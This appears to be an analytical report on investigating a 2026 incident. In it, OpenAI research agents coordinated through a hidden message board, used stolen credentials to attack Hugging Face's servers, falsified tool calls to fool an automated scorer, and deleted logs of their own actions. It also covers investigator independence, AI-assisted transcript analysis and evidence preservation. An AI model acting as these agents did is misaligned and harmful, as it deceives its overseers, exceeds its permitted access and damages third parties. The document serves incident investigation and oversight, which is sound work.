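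Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

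His argument is plausible, but it implies that the more dangerous the finding, the stronger the case for withholding the evidence. The public would then be least able to check the findings that most need checking. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in redaction, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider who has not seen the evidence cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

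| Engagement | What the company could remove | Could METR tell readers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Any non-public information except general scope and terms | Yes | Nothing important removed beyond what the report notes |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, October 2026 | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | Not independently | Readers cannot tell |
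| Anthropic access terms, October 2026 | Narrowly defined items | Yes, and METR may dispute them | |
| Anthropic research assessment, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Yes | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

The Hugging Face inquiry and the November assessment had similar redaction terms but opposite results, probably because they covered different subjects. Transcripts of agents attacking a website contain relatively few trade secrets, while data on how a company trains its models contain many. This is a bad sign for investigations into the causes of incidents. According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July that outside investigators be able to analyse training data, which is close to the material Anthropic cut in November. Investigators who accept a broad right to redact because it did little harm in August may lose most of their evidence when they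 ask how training produced the behaviour.

### Can voluntary access produce independence?

Some critics think better contract terms would not be enough, because the underlying problem is that developers decide whether to let anyone in. Set out in steps, their argument is as follows:

1. A developer that lets investigators in voluntarily can refuse them next time.
2. Investigators cannot do their work without transcripts, models and staff that the developer controls.
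3. Investigators who want to keep working therefore have a reason to avoid findings or wording that would make a developer regret the invitation.
4. Outsiders cannot tell whether investigators have acted on that reason, because they would need the same evidence to check.
5. An investigation is independent only if its findings do not depend on the goodwill of the organisation under investigation, and if outsiders can verify this.
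6. Voluntary access therefore cannot produce an independent investigation.

Nobody seriously disputes the first step. The second is slightly too strong, because outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without any access. According to The Straits Times, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, an incident OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. Victims also have their own logs. But neither a reporter nor a victim could have read the agents' reasoning, so the second step holds for most questions about why a model acted as it did.

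In a footnote, METR largely concedes the third step. The investigators said they feared that developers would stop inviting any outsiders, not just them. That fear could affect a draft in the same way as worry about their own prospects.

METR has publicly criticised a developer and kept its access, which is some evidence against the fourth step. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey that METR said provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Three months later, Anthropic opened its research data to METR. METR criticised the company again in November, writing that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating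 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

So an investigator can sometimes criticize a company without losing access. But this is only one company, and its chief executive has campaigned for outside evaluators, so shutting out the best-known one would have embarrassed him. The record also includes only the criticisms METR published, not any it softened or dropped.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. If independence has to be complete, the conclusion follows, and the Hugging Face inquiry was not independent. If independence has separate parts, voluntary access rules out only some of them. A contract signed before the evidence is gathered can guarantee the right to publish, and donors can remove the need for a fee. But no contract can make a developer sign another one, so investigators who rely on invitations will always have weak independence in appointment and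 future work, however good their other terms.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, left OpenAI in 2021. She told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that AI companies could allow outside access because outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison weakens the claim that trade secrets make strong outside scrutiny impossible. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, believed the July incident was unprecedented but said he could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Selective reporting would distort the overall record even if every published investigation were excellent.

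The best defense of the August inquiry is that it produced facts nobody else had. The outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' main aim and documented the falsified tool calls. They could do this because they arrived while OpenAI was still investigating, and because OpenAI supplied more data when they objected to the early datasets. OpenAI's spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent, and Wijk and colleagues used similar language.

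This reply shows that the inquiry was useful, but critics can accept that and still deny that it was independent. The strength of the reply also depends on what the inquiry is compared with. In late July the realistic alternative was for OpenAI to investigate alone, and the negotiated inquiry was clearly better than that. A legislator deciding how to handle future incidents has more options, and would need a different argument to settle for voluntary access.

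The pressure on the investigators gives them reasons to be lenient with the developer and hardly any to be unfair to it. Findings in the existing reports that embarrass OpenAI, such as the finding that roughly 700 agents joined the attack, therefore deserve more confidence than reassuring ones. One of the reassuring statements, that no important redactions remained, rests on METR's word.

### When the investigator ran the test

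The parts of independence above are too narrow because they concern only the investigator's relationship with the developer. In its report of 4 August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute described how Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in a test that the institute itself had run.

The institute is fairly independent of Anthropic. It is a government body, so Anthropic neither appoints nor pays its staff. It had run the test itself, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to give it access, and it published its first account more than eleven weeks before Anthropic's assessment of 23 October. However, it wants developers to keep giving it early access to models, so it shares METR's problem to some extent.

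But some questions worth asking are about the institute itself. Its staff decided to connect the model to the internet, and they were responsible for the instructions and for monitoring the runs. Any of these choices could turn out to be a contributing factor, meaning a condition that made the incident possible or worse but was not enough to cause it alone. The institute appointed itself to investigate those questions, set its own scope, held the records and edited the report.

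The definition therefore needs to cover every organisation whose decisions may have contributed to the incident, not just the developer. This means an investigator can be independent on one question but not on another. The institute is a fairly independent source on what Claude did, but it has an interest in whether the test is judged to have been sensibly designed and supervised. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it looks better if the test is blamed. Their conflicting interests make a fact that both accept more credible, although both were describing the same runs.

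The wider definition also covers cases that the narrower one misses, such as Irregular's inquiry into exercises it had built itself. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and the next month Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. If the seven questions had included whether earlier testing should have given a warning, METR would have been reviewing its own work. METR is also investigating the January incident caused by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, after reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model in March. It would be an awkward choice to investigate the UK institute's test, since the institute is a partner and one of its funders.

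## Staffing, access and the use of AI to read the evidence

The three investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices were all AI safety researchers, which suited an inquiry into why agents had behaved as they did. Somebody also had to trace an intrusion through two companies' servers, explain how OpenAI's test systems worked, and find out why staff had let the tests continue. These jobs need different training, and several organisations shared them in 2026.

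### Skills and who supplied them

Specialists in digital forensics establish which account logged in, which files were taken and what the intruder changed. CrowdStrike did this work for OpenAI, and Hugging Face hired its own specialists. Forensic evidence linked the two companies' cases on 20 July. OpenAI reports that, besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own records, along with an outside storage account that the agents had used. JFrog, which makes the package store software, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the repairs.

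Forensics is weaker at establishing what an agent was trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was judging from its actions, because Hugging Face did not have its reasoning.

METR and Redwood supplied the machine-learning research. People who know how developers train models can make sense of behaviour in a transcript that a security analyst might misread. For example, the agents showed concern that the automated scorer would read their commands, but apparently none that it might read their chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that what could look like carelessness may be a habit from training, since OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising models for what they write in their chain of thought.

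Solving other puzzles requires knowledge of the developer's infrastructure. One agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Its container (the isolated software environment it ran in) had reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. An outsider who did not know about the reset might suspect that another agent was impersonating the first. In a similar puzzle, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, which helped to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that they do not know why the agents stopped together.

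Interviews can recover information that nobody wrote down. The METR team asked to speak with people who were investigating the incident, and it interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mostly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had compiled the data. To learn why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, an interviewer would need to talk to those staff, preferably before they had read the published accounts, because people who know how an event ended tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

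On-call staff knew about the message board in June, but OpenAI writes that its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response when engineers were repairing the store on 5 and 6 July. Somebody trained to study organisations would instead start by asking why the information had not reached those leaders. METR's agreement excluded this question. CrowdStrike may have looked into it, since the firm helped OpenAI identify changes to its policies and procedures, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers. The inquiry was therefore weakest in organisational expertise, which it needed to explain the missed warnings.

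### Six days at OpenAI

The METR team could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and stayed until ten each night, according to The Indian Express. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's staff extracted the data it requested. The team also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, although The Decoder notes that METR's July proposal had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved.

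Depending on the developer to extract the data is a serious limitation, because whoever writes the search decides which evidence investigators see. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find out how the break-in worked, but it was poorly suited to learning what most of the agents had been doing. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and extracted all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained both the message board's location and the prefix agents put on their messages.

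| Visit | Evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | A partial draft that drew no confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | The same transcripts, with time to decode files from the board | Approximate times for the agents' actions, a better account of how they reasoned about ethics, and signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
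| 15 to 16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | How hundreds of agents had organised their projects, and that some had falsified tool calls |

Until their last visit, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in a project. On that visit they learned that it was a name, usually that of one agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

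On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because rebuilding the full data would take substantial extra time. The draft report of 7 August stated that the transcripts probably held only a minority of the activity. Five days later OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test and invited the team back for a third visit to see a more complete set. OpenAI lost nothing by granting the right to publish limitations, and that right turned out to be a practical way of getting evidence.

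To test whether the new set was complete, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. For 93 messages, the agents found the exact action that wrote the message, and for six more they found an agent that had probably written it. They could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is a little stronger than the sample supports, since one failure in 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%. They estimate that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many have missing stretches.

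A second test covered timing. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. The estimates could still be wrong by hours in stretches where agents seldom saw a clock.

METR's own precautions also limit how many people can work on an inquiry. Its confidentiality policy restricts the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by an animal codename. Staff practise answering awkward questions before they start. These rules address developers' fear of leaks, but they also mean few colleagues can review the evidence and catch mistakes.

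### Why AI systems read most of it

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Even at only a million tokens each, the transcripts would have held about a billion words. Three people reading at an ordinary pace for eight hours a day would have needed roughly 11 years to read them.

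The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the team process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. In principle, that is enough to read a billion words in a few minutes.

The analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages, then rated and wrote up what they found. This created a new backlog, because their output came to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

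Some of the errors were the kind a careless assistant makes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. People can catch such mistakes if they think to count again.

In other cases, the model failed to recognise evidence it had been given. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the team found only through follow-up work. A later search for such calls still missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board. Hjalmar Wijk told the New York Times, in the report carried by The Indian Express, that the agents' private vocabulary also led to mistakes in the analysis. For instance, they used "poisoned" to describe an agent that had seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify it.

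Wijk said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had labelled the change as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case. Its assessment was even less accurate. It replied that the first write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

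A credulous AI reader is more dangerous than a careless one because its errors all lean the same way. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were. Readers can allow for this by checking how much each finding depends on a model's judgement. The figure of more than 70,000 messages and files came mostly from matching patterns in the text, so a model's sympathy had little room to affect it. The finding that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans deserves less confidence because it depends heavily on how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted the agents' reasoning.

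Ryan Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also write that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. They are right that the realistic alternative was to leave most of the evidence unread. Investigators should therefore measure how often their AI analysts are wrong, just as laboratories measure the error of their instruments.

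### When the analyst is also a suspect

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the evidence about it. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the investigators warned this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation.

The most alarming possibility is that the analysis agents lied. Copies of the same model had knowingly helped other agents with forbidden work, and reading about that collusion might have prompted the analysis agents to collude too. The team noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have detected any. A likelier problem is that the model reasons in similar ways to the agents it was judging, and so finds their excuses reasonable. The analysis agents' credulity fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model from another company might have been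 just as easy to persuade.

OpenAI also controlled the setup of the AI model used for the analysis. Its filters against hacking interfered with the work at first, so OpenAI let the team use GPT-5.6 Sol without them and also provided a version with fewer restrictions. The team called removing the filters crucial. But needing the developer's permission to make the analysis software work gives an investigator another reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

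Using a rival's commercial model would have meant sending OpenAI's unredacted transcripts to that rival. The investigators could have avoided this by running an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, on OpenAI's own machines. It might have been less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could still have served as a check.

Hugging Face had already done something similar for a different reason. It first sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models for analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company. AI agents went through the full log of the attacker's actions and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model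 before they need it.

That advice also suits investigators, although Hugging Face gave no error rate for its own analysis. Hugging Face was also partly lucky. At the time it did not know which model had attacked it and thought it might have been an open-weight one, so it could not have ruled out that the same model was behind the attack and the analysis. Investigators who don't yet know which model was responsible need a second model for the analysis, unrelated to the first.

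### How to test an AI analyst

The METR team read selected passages itself and spot-checked the agents' work. A stricter test would produce an error rate, and investigators could run it in four steps:

1. Define the behaviour in writing, with examples that people have agreed on, before any model starts searching.
2. Insert known cases into copies of real transcripts, mix them with unaltered ones and count how many the analyst finds. Keep the copies apart from the original evidence.
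3. Give the same transcripts to two models from different developers, neither of them involved in the incident if possible, and have people read every case on which they disagree.
4. Have people read a random sample of what the models flagged and another of what they did not.

Investigators can also use the planted cases to test whether the AI analyst believes excuses too easily. Suppose they plant 100 cases. In 50, the agent simply carries out the act, and in the other 50 it first writes a plausible excuse. The analyst finds 45 of the plain cases and 35 of those with excuses. It finds 80 of the 100 overall, but it misses three times as many cases when the agent writes an excuse.

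Now suppose that this analyst flags 96 transcripts in the real evidence. That is the number in which Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls, though the test here is invented. If the analyst finds only 80% of cases, the 96 are probably about 80% of the true total. The correction is:

estimated real cases = transcripts flagged × share of flags that are genuine ÷ share of planted cases found

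If every flag is genuine, this gives 96 × 1 ÷ 0.8 = 120, so the analyst has missed about 24. Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. An analyst that finds 80 of 100 planted cases could have a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%, which puts the total between roughly 110 and 135. The result also depends on two assumptions:

| Assumption | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|
| All flags are genuine, and the analyst finds 80% of real cases | 120 |
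| One flag in ten is a false alarm | 108 |
| Real cases all come with excuses, so the analyst finds 70% | 137 |
| Both of these changes | 123 |

False alarms can be far more common than one in ten. When the METR team searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten hits, and only three to six were real. The problem is probably small for the falsified tool calls, because the count of 96 includes only cases that follow-up work found to be clear.

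The assumption that planted cases resemble real ones is harder to defend. Wijk and colleagues think their search missed cases mainly because the falsification was complex and often happened in background processes. People writing test cases in a hurry would probably produce simpler ones, which are easier to find. The analyst's true success rate would then be below 80% and the real total above 120. The calculation also cannot correct for kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

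Investigators can also use the second model to estimate the total number of cases without planting any. Suppose that, after people have removed the false alarms, the first model has found 96 cases and the second 90, including 72 that both found. The first model found 72 of the second's 90 cases, or 80%, so the estimated total is again 96 divided by 0.8, or 120. This works only if the two models miss cases for unrelated reasons. If both miss the subtlest cases, the estimate will be too low, and two models from the same developer are more likely to miss the same ones.

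Having people read transcripts is a poor way to count rare cases. If 24 cases remain among about 1,200 unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 50 transcripts would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. One person would also need over a year to read 50 transcripts of a million tokens each, so people would have to sample passages and would find even fewer cases. People should still read these passages, because they may notice behaviour that nobody told the models to look for.

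## Preserving logs and transcripts

OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the package store that held the board, so they could have changed its messages. The investigators had to judge whether the copy was still accurate before relying on it.

### Which records disappear first

In its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises responders to collect the shortest-lived data first, starting with network connections, login sessions and the contents of memory. The guide predates AI agents and does not cover transcripts, but the same principle applies to them.

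| Record | How it usually disappears | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and running containers | Within seconds or hours, when a process ends or a container resets | Which programs the agent was running, including any it left in the background |
| Network and credential logs | Within days or months, as new entries replace old ones | Which systems the agent contacted, when, and with whose credentials |
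| Transcripts | When the developer deletes them, though parts can vanish earlier | The agent's instructions, reasoning and actions |
| Shared storage | When somebody clears or rebuilds it | What agents passed to one another and what they took |
| Alerts and staff messages | Within months or years, under the company's deletion rules | What staff knew, when they knew it and why they acted as they did |

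A container's memory is worth preserving because a transcript may end before the agent's programs do. In July, one agent's background program posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but the container may instead have kept running after the agent stopped. A copy of the container's memory might have shown which happened. Such copies are hard to get from agents that move around. Hugging Face described its attacker as working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and each sandbox's memory would be lost when it closed.

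Credential logs are less useful when agents share a login. Many of OpenAI's research workloads were designed to use the same credential for the package store, so a log entry showing that credential would not by itself identify the agent. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July as part of its repairs to the store.

The table shows only the typical order. Shared storage often lasts longer than a network log, but when OpenAI switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, a whole message board disappeared from the live system at once. OpenAI reports that it had preserved a copy of the old store's storage the day before, so the messages may survive there. The METR team saw no messages posted between 26 June and 6 July. Staff messages usually last longest, and they may be the only written record of why on-call staff let the run of 27 June continue.

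### How to preserve the records

Investigators in other fields have long used the following safeguards, and most of them require preparation before an incident:

1. Issue a preservation order. As soon as somebody suspects an incident, a named person tells the staff who run each system to stop automatic deletion, postpone rebuilds and copy the most short-lived records first.
2. Keep copies where the agent cannot write. The copying should run continuously from outside the sandbox, under credentials that no agent holds.
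3. Hash every copy. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. If somebody computes the hash again later and gets the same string, the file has not changed.
4. Synchronise the clocks. Every machine takes its time from the same source and records it in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Staff note any clock that was wrong, and by how much.
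5. Document the chain of custody, which is the history of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), an international guideline on handling digital evidence, asks for a record of who accessed the evidence, when, where and why, along with any changes they could not avoid.

The preservation order can conflict with the need to stop the incident. Killing an agent's process ends the harm but also destroys whatever was only in its memory. OpenAI's containment work on 20 July included shutting down the agents' pods and reimaging compromised machines (wiping them and reinstalling their software). It was more careful with the files that agents had kept in an outside storage account, preserving them and removing them from public view. If OpenAI had deleted them, it would have lost the credentials that connected its case to Hugging Face's.

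Where the system allows it, responders can cut off a container's network access, pause the container and copy its memory before shutting it down. They may not have time to do this by hand while agents are creating administrator accounts, so developers should automate these steps and practise them.

The July transcripts show why copies should be kept where agents can't reach them. Agents could open some logs of their own actions inside their containers, and many edited or deleted them. This didn't affect the transcripts the METR team read, which a separate mechanism had recorded. The agents usually realised that the logs they could reach were not the ones that mattered, but some deleted them anyway in case it helped.

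Hashing has to start early to be useful. A hash computed on 20 July can prove that nobody changed the message board copy after that date, but it cannot show whether anyone changed the board earlier. A developer can make earlier changes detectable by hashing each hour's entries together with the previous hour's hash and sending the result to a separate machine. Suppose an agent with administrator rights deletes a message from 10 July on 19 July. When investigators recompute the hashes, those for that hour and every later hour will no longer match the stored copies. The investigators will then know which hour's entries were altered, but they will need a separate copy of the entries to recover the message.

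Two accurate accounts can give different dates for the same event if they use different time zones. Many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, which was 18:30 on 11 July at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

The transcripts' lack of timestamps for individual actions was a more serious problem. OpenAI told the METR team that it could not reconstruct all of them with the time and computing power available. The team estimated the missing times by assuming that an agent's steps were evenly spaced between one clock reading and the next. To test this method, the team hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times also tended to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating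 was easy.

Errors like these can change who gets credit for an idea. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method spread across the message board. Wijk and colleagues do not know why no other agent copied the earlier methods in two of these cases, but one possibility they suggest is that the estimated times are wrong. Saving a timestamp with each action would have removed the doubt about the timing with almost no effort.

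The chain of custody also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they lost track of which agent had written one passage they paraphrase. They added some other examples after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the transcripts. Investigators can prevent this by recording the transcript's identifier and the passage's position with every excerpt when they copy it. OpenAI assured the team that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction. Hashes made when OpenAI first recorded the transcripts could have confirmed this.

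### Gaps in the Hugging Face evidence

The copy of 20 July contained about 20 million files and directories, of which roughly 1.2 million began with the prefix that agents put on their messages. Most of these entries were fragments of larger files. The METR team pieced together 5,855 files and identified about 63,000 separate messages. It decoded 4,489 of the files, but the other 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted. The team ran or inspected only a small share of the decoded files.

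The remaining 18.8 million entries could have hidden another message board. The METR team examined them with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that the entries did not look like deliberate communication. Most seemed to be by-products of agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the package store.

Agents also communicated in places the copy did not cover. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package store. The METR team had a similar understanding but did not check it carefully. Outside the store, agents exchanged some files through an external service and through datasets on Hugging Face. The team's searches suggested that these channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

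Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board before OpenAI copied it. They found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but they found no attempt that succeeded, and they saw little reason for agents to alter the board. They cannot rule it out, because by 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran the store. The team had no transcripts from the agents that took over those machines, so it could not check what those agents did.

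The period of risk may be longer than that one day. Agents obtained administrator credentials for the store itself on 13 July, and the METR team does not know whether or how they used them. If those credentials allowed agents to edit messages, they could have done so for about a week before OpenAI copied the board.

Some of the board's messages are partly protected against such changes because the agents signed them cryptographically, which lets a reader check that the holder of a particular key wrote the text. Agents began doing this themselves after one admitted on 13 July that it had accidentally impersonated another, which was possible because anybody on the board could post under any name. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and the METR team found 429 signed messages. An agent with administrator rights could still delete a signed message, but could not change its wording unnoticed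 without the author's key. Signed messages make up less than 1% of the total and include almost none of the earlier planning.

The transcripts also have gaps, partly because each container reset wiped an agent's most recent activity. The METR team first estimated that agents lost 7.5% of their running time on the board this way, but it considers that figure too high and estimates that around 3 to 4% of activity was lost.

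The resets came in waves, so an average does not show when the losses occurred. Two of the larger waves came late on 10 July and early on 11 July. At around 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent found the flaw that let it read files from a Hugging Face server. Some of the missing activity may therefore come from the hours just before the attack grew, when a small loss could matter more than on a quiet day.

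Other transcripts stop before the end of the run, when agents submit their answers. The METR team did not carefully investigate which cheating methods agents used when they submitted, and the missing endings would have made that harder.

### Falsified tool calls

Falsified tool calls affect at least 96 of the surviving transcripts, about 7% of the total. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach did not prevent this, because the information was already false when OpenAI's systems recorded it.

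All the cases the METR team found were small and easy to spot. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript shows an obvious test word instead. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that larger falsifications went unnoticed. Before agents could falsify anything, they had to take preparatory steps that are visible in the transcript. Tampering that erased its own traces would have been much harder than the tests the team saw, so the team would expect to find attempts of intermediate difficulty, and it found none. Agents usually shared their progress on the message board, and the team saw no announcement of such a success, although it did not search thoroughly for one. Some agents hoped to wipe parts of their transcripts by triggering container resets,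 but they had repeatedly failed.

The argument from missing intermediate cases works well for agents that cooperated. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 transcripts contained successful tests, and agents spent the following days improving the technique where other agents could see their work. The argument is weaker for an agent that made a breakthrough and kept it secret. It also depends on searches by AI classifiers, which had missed some known cases. The team accepts that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

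Undetected falsification would probably damage some findings more than others. An agent trying to fool the scorer had a reason to fake solving its task, but no similar reason to fake its part in the attack on Hugging Face, which has its own logs of the attack. A cautious investigator would accept a transcript up to the first sign that the agent was preparing to falsify tool calls, then treat every later output as unconfirmed until another record supports it.

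### Estimating how much is missing

Investigators can only estimate how many records are missing. They can do this by checking one set of records against another, as the METR team did when it traced 100 random messages from the board back to the transcripts.

It helps to start with a simpler case in which investigators trace all 100 messages. They might conclude that nothing is missing, but a sample can miss a small gap by luck. If a share *p* of all messages came from agents outside the dataset, the chance of drawing 100 messages and finding none of them would be:

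(1 − *p*)^100

For 95% confidence, investigators find the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 0.03, because 0.97 to the power of 100 is just under 0.05. Even with a perfect result from 100 messages, about 3% of the board's 63,000 messages, or roughly 1,900, could still be missing.

When no sampled item is missing, a quick approximation is to divide three by the size of the sample. The limit rises if some items are missing:

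| Messages sampled | Messages not traced | Share that could be missing, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 7 | 13% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Two of these rows correspond to the METR team's result. One message had no identifiable author, so agents outside the dataset could have written up to 4.7% of the messages. Seven messages had no identifiable action, so up to 13% of the activity could be missing from the dataset, even though most of the agents responsible are in it. The team estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity, which is within that limit.

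The first attempt to measure how complete the transcripts were used too small a sample to give a precise estimate. In early August the METR team identified 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and traced three of them to its transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and found six. Three of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages that result is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 48%. Six of 15 is compatible with 16% to 68%, so the transcripts might have covered most of the attack. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to about 20% to 30%. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% because its search had missed some matches.

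The METR team was right to warn that its transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, but its 15 messages gave little support for that claim. The second search also showed that failing to find a record is weak evidence that it is missing. Investigators should search again, preferably with a different method, before concluding that a record is lost.

A sample drawn from the message board also cannot reveal messages that somebody deleted from it. To detect deletions, investigators would need to sample successful posts from the agents' transcripts and look for each message in the copy of the board. Transcripts also contain the messages that agents read, so investigators could compare the wording an agent saw on 10 July with the wording OpenAI copied on 20 July.

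OpenAI's final search selected only transcripts that mentioned the board, so it would also have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Evidence about such an agent would have to come from another source, such as Hugging Face's records.

### Comparing records held by different parties

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July, and Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed. The reconstruction sorts the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups. According to the summary Schneier quotes, these are the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher.

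Hugging Face rebuilt the agents' actions from logs they had left on another company's code sandbox, then matched them with its own platform logs. The match is important because agents that control a machine may be able to alter its logs. To fake an action that appears in both places, an agent would have had to change records on both companies' systems. The AI systems that Hugging Face used for its analysis also helped separate real damage from decoys, which are actions that could mislead a defender about what the attacker had achieved.

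The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* can be set beside the dates that the METR team worked out from OpenAI's transcripts:

| Date | Actions Hugging Face recovered | Events in the METR team's account (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents gained control of an outside customer's sandbox in the morning |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 |
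| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stopped at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents |

The two accounts are consistent. Both put the peak on 11 July, which has about 44% of the recovered actions. The large number of actions on 9 July seems to come from the outside sandbox, which agents had taken over that morning, rather than from Hugging Face's servers, because the agents did not yet have working credentials for the site.

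Agreement between two parties' accounts means less if one party supplied the other's evidence. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Fortune reported, and Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. But Hugging Face had already counted more than 17,000 recorded events in its 16 July disclosure, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The two counts may use slightly different units, but they are close enough to suggest that Hugging Face had most of its evidence before OpenAI could influence it.

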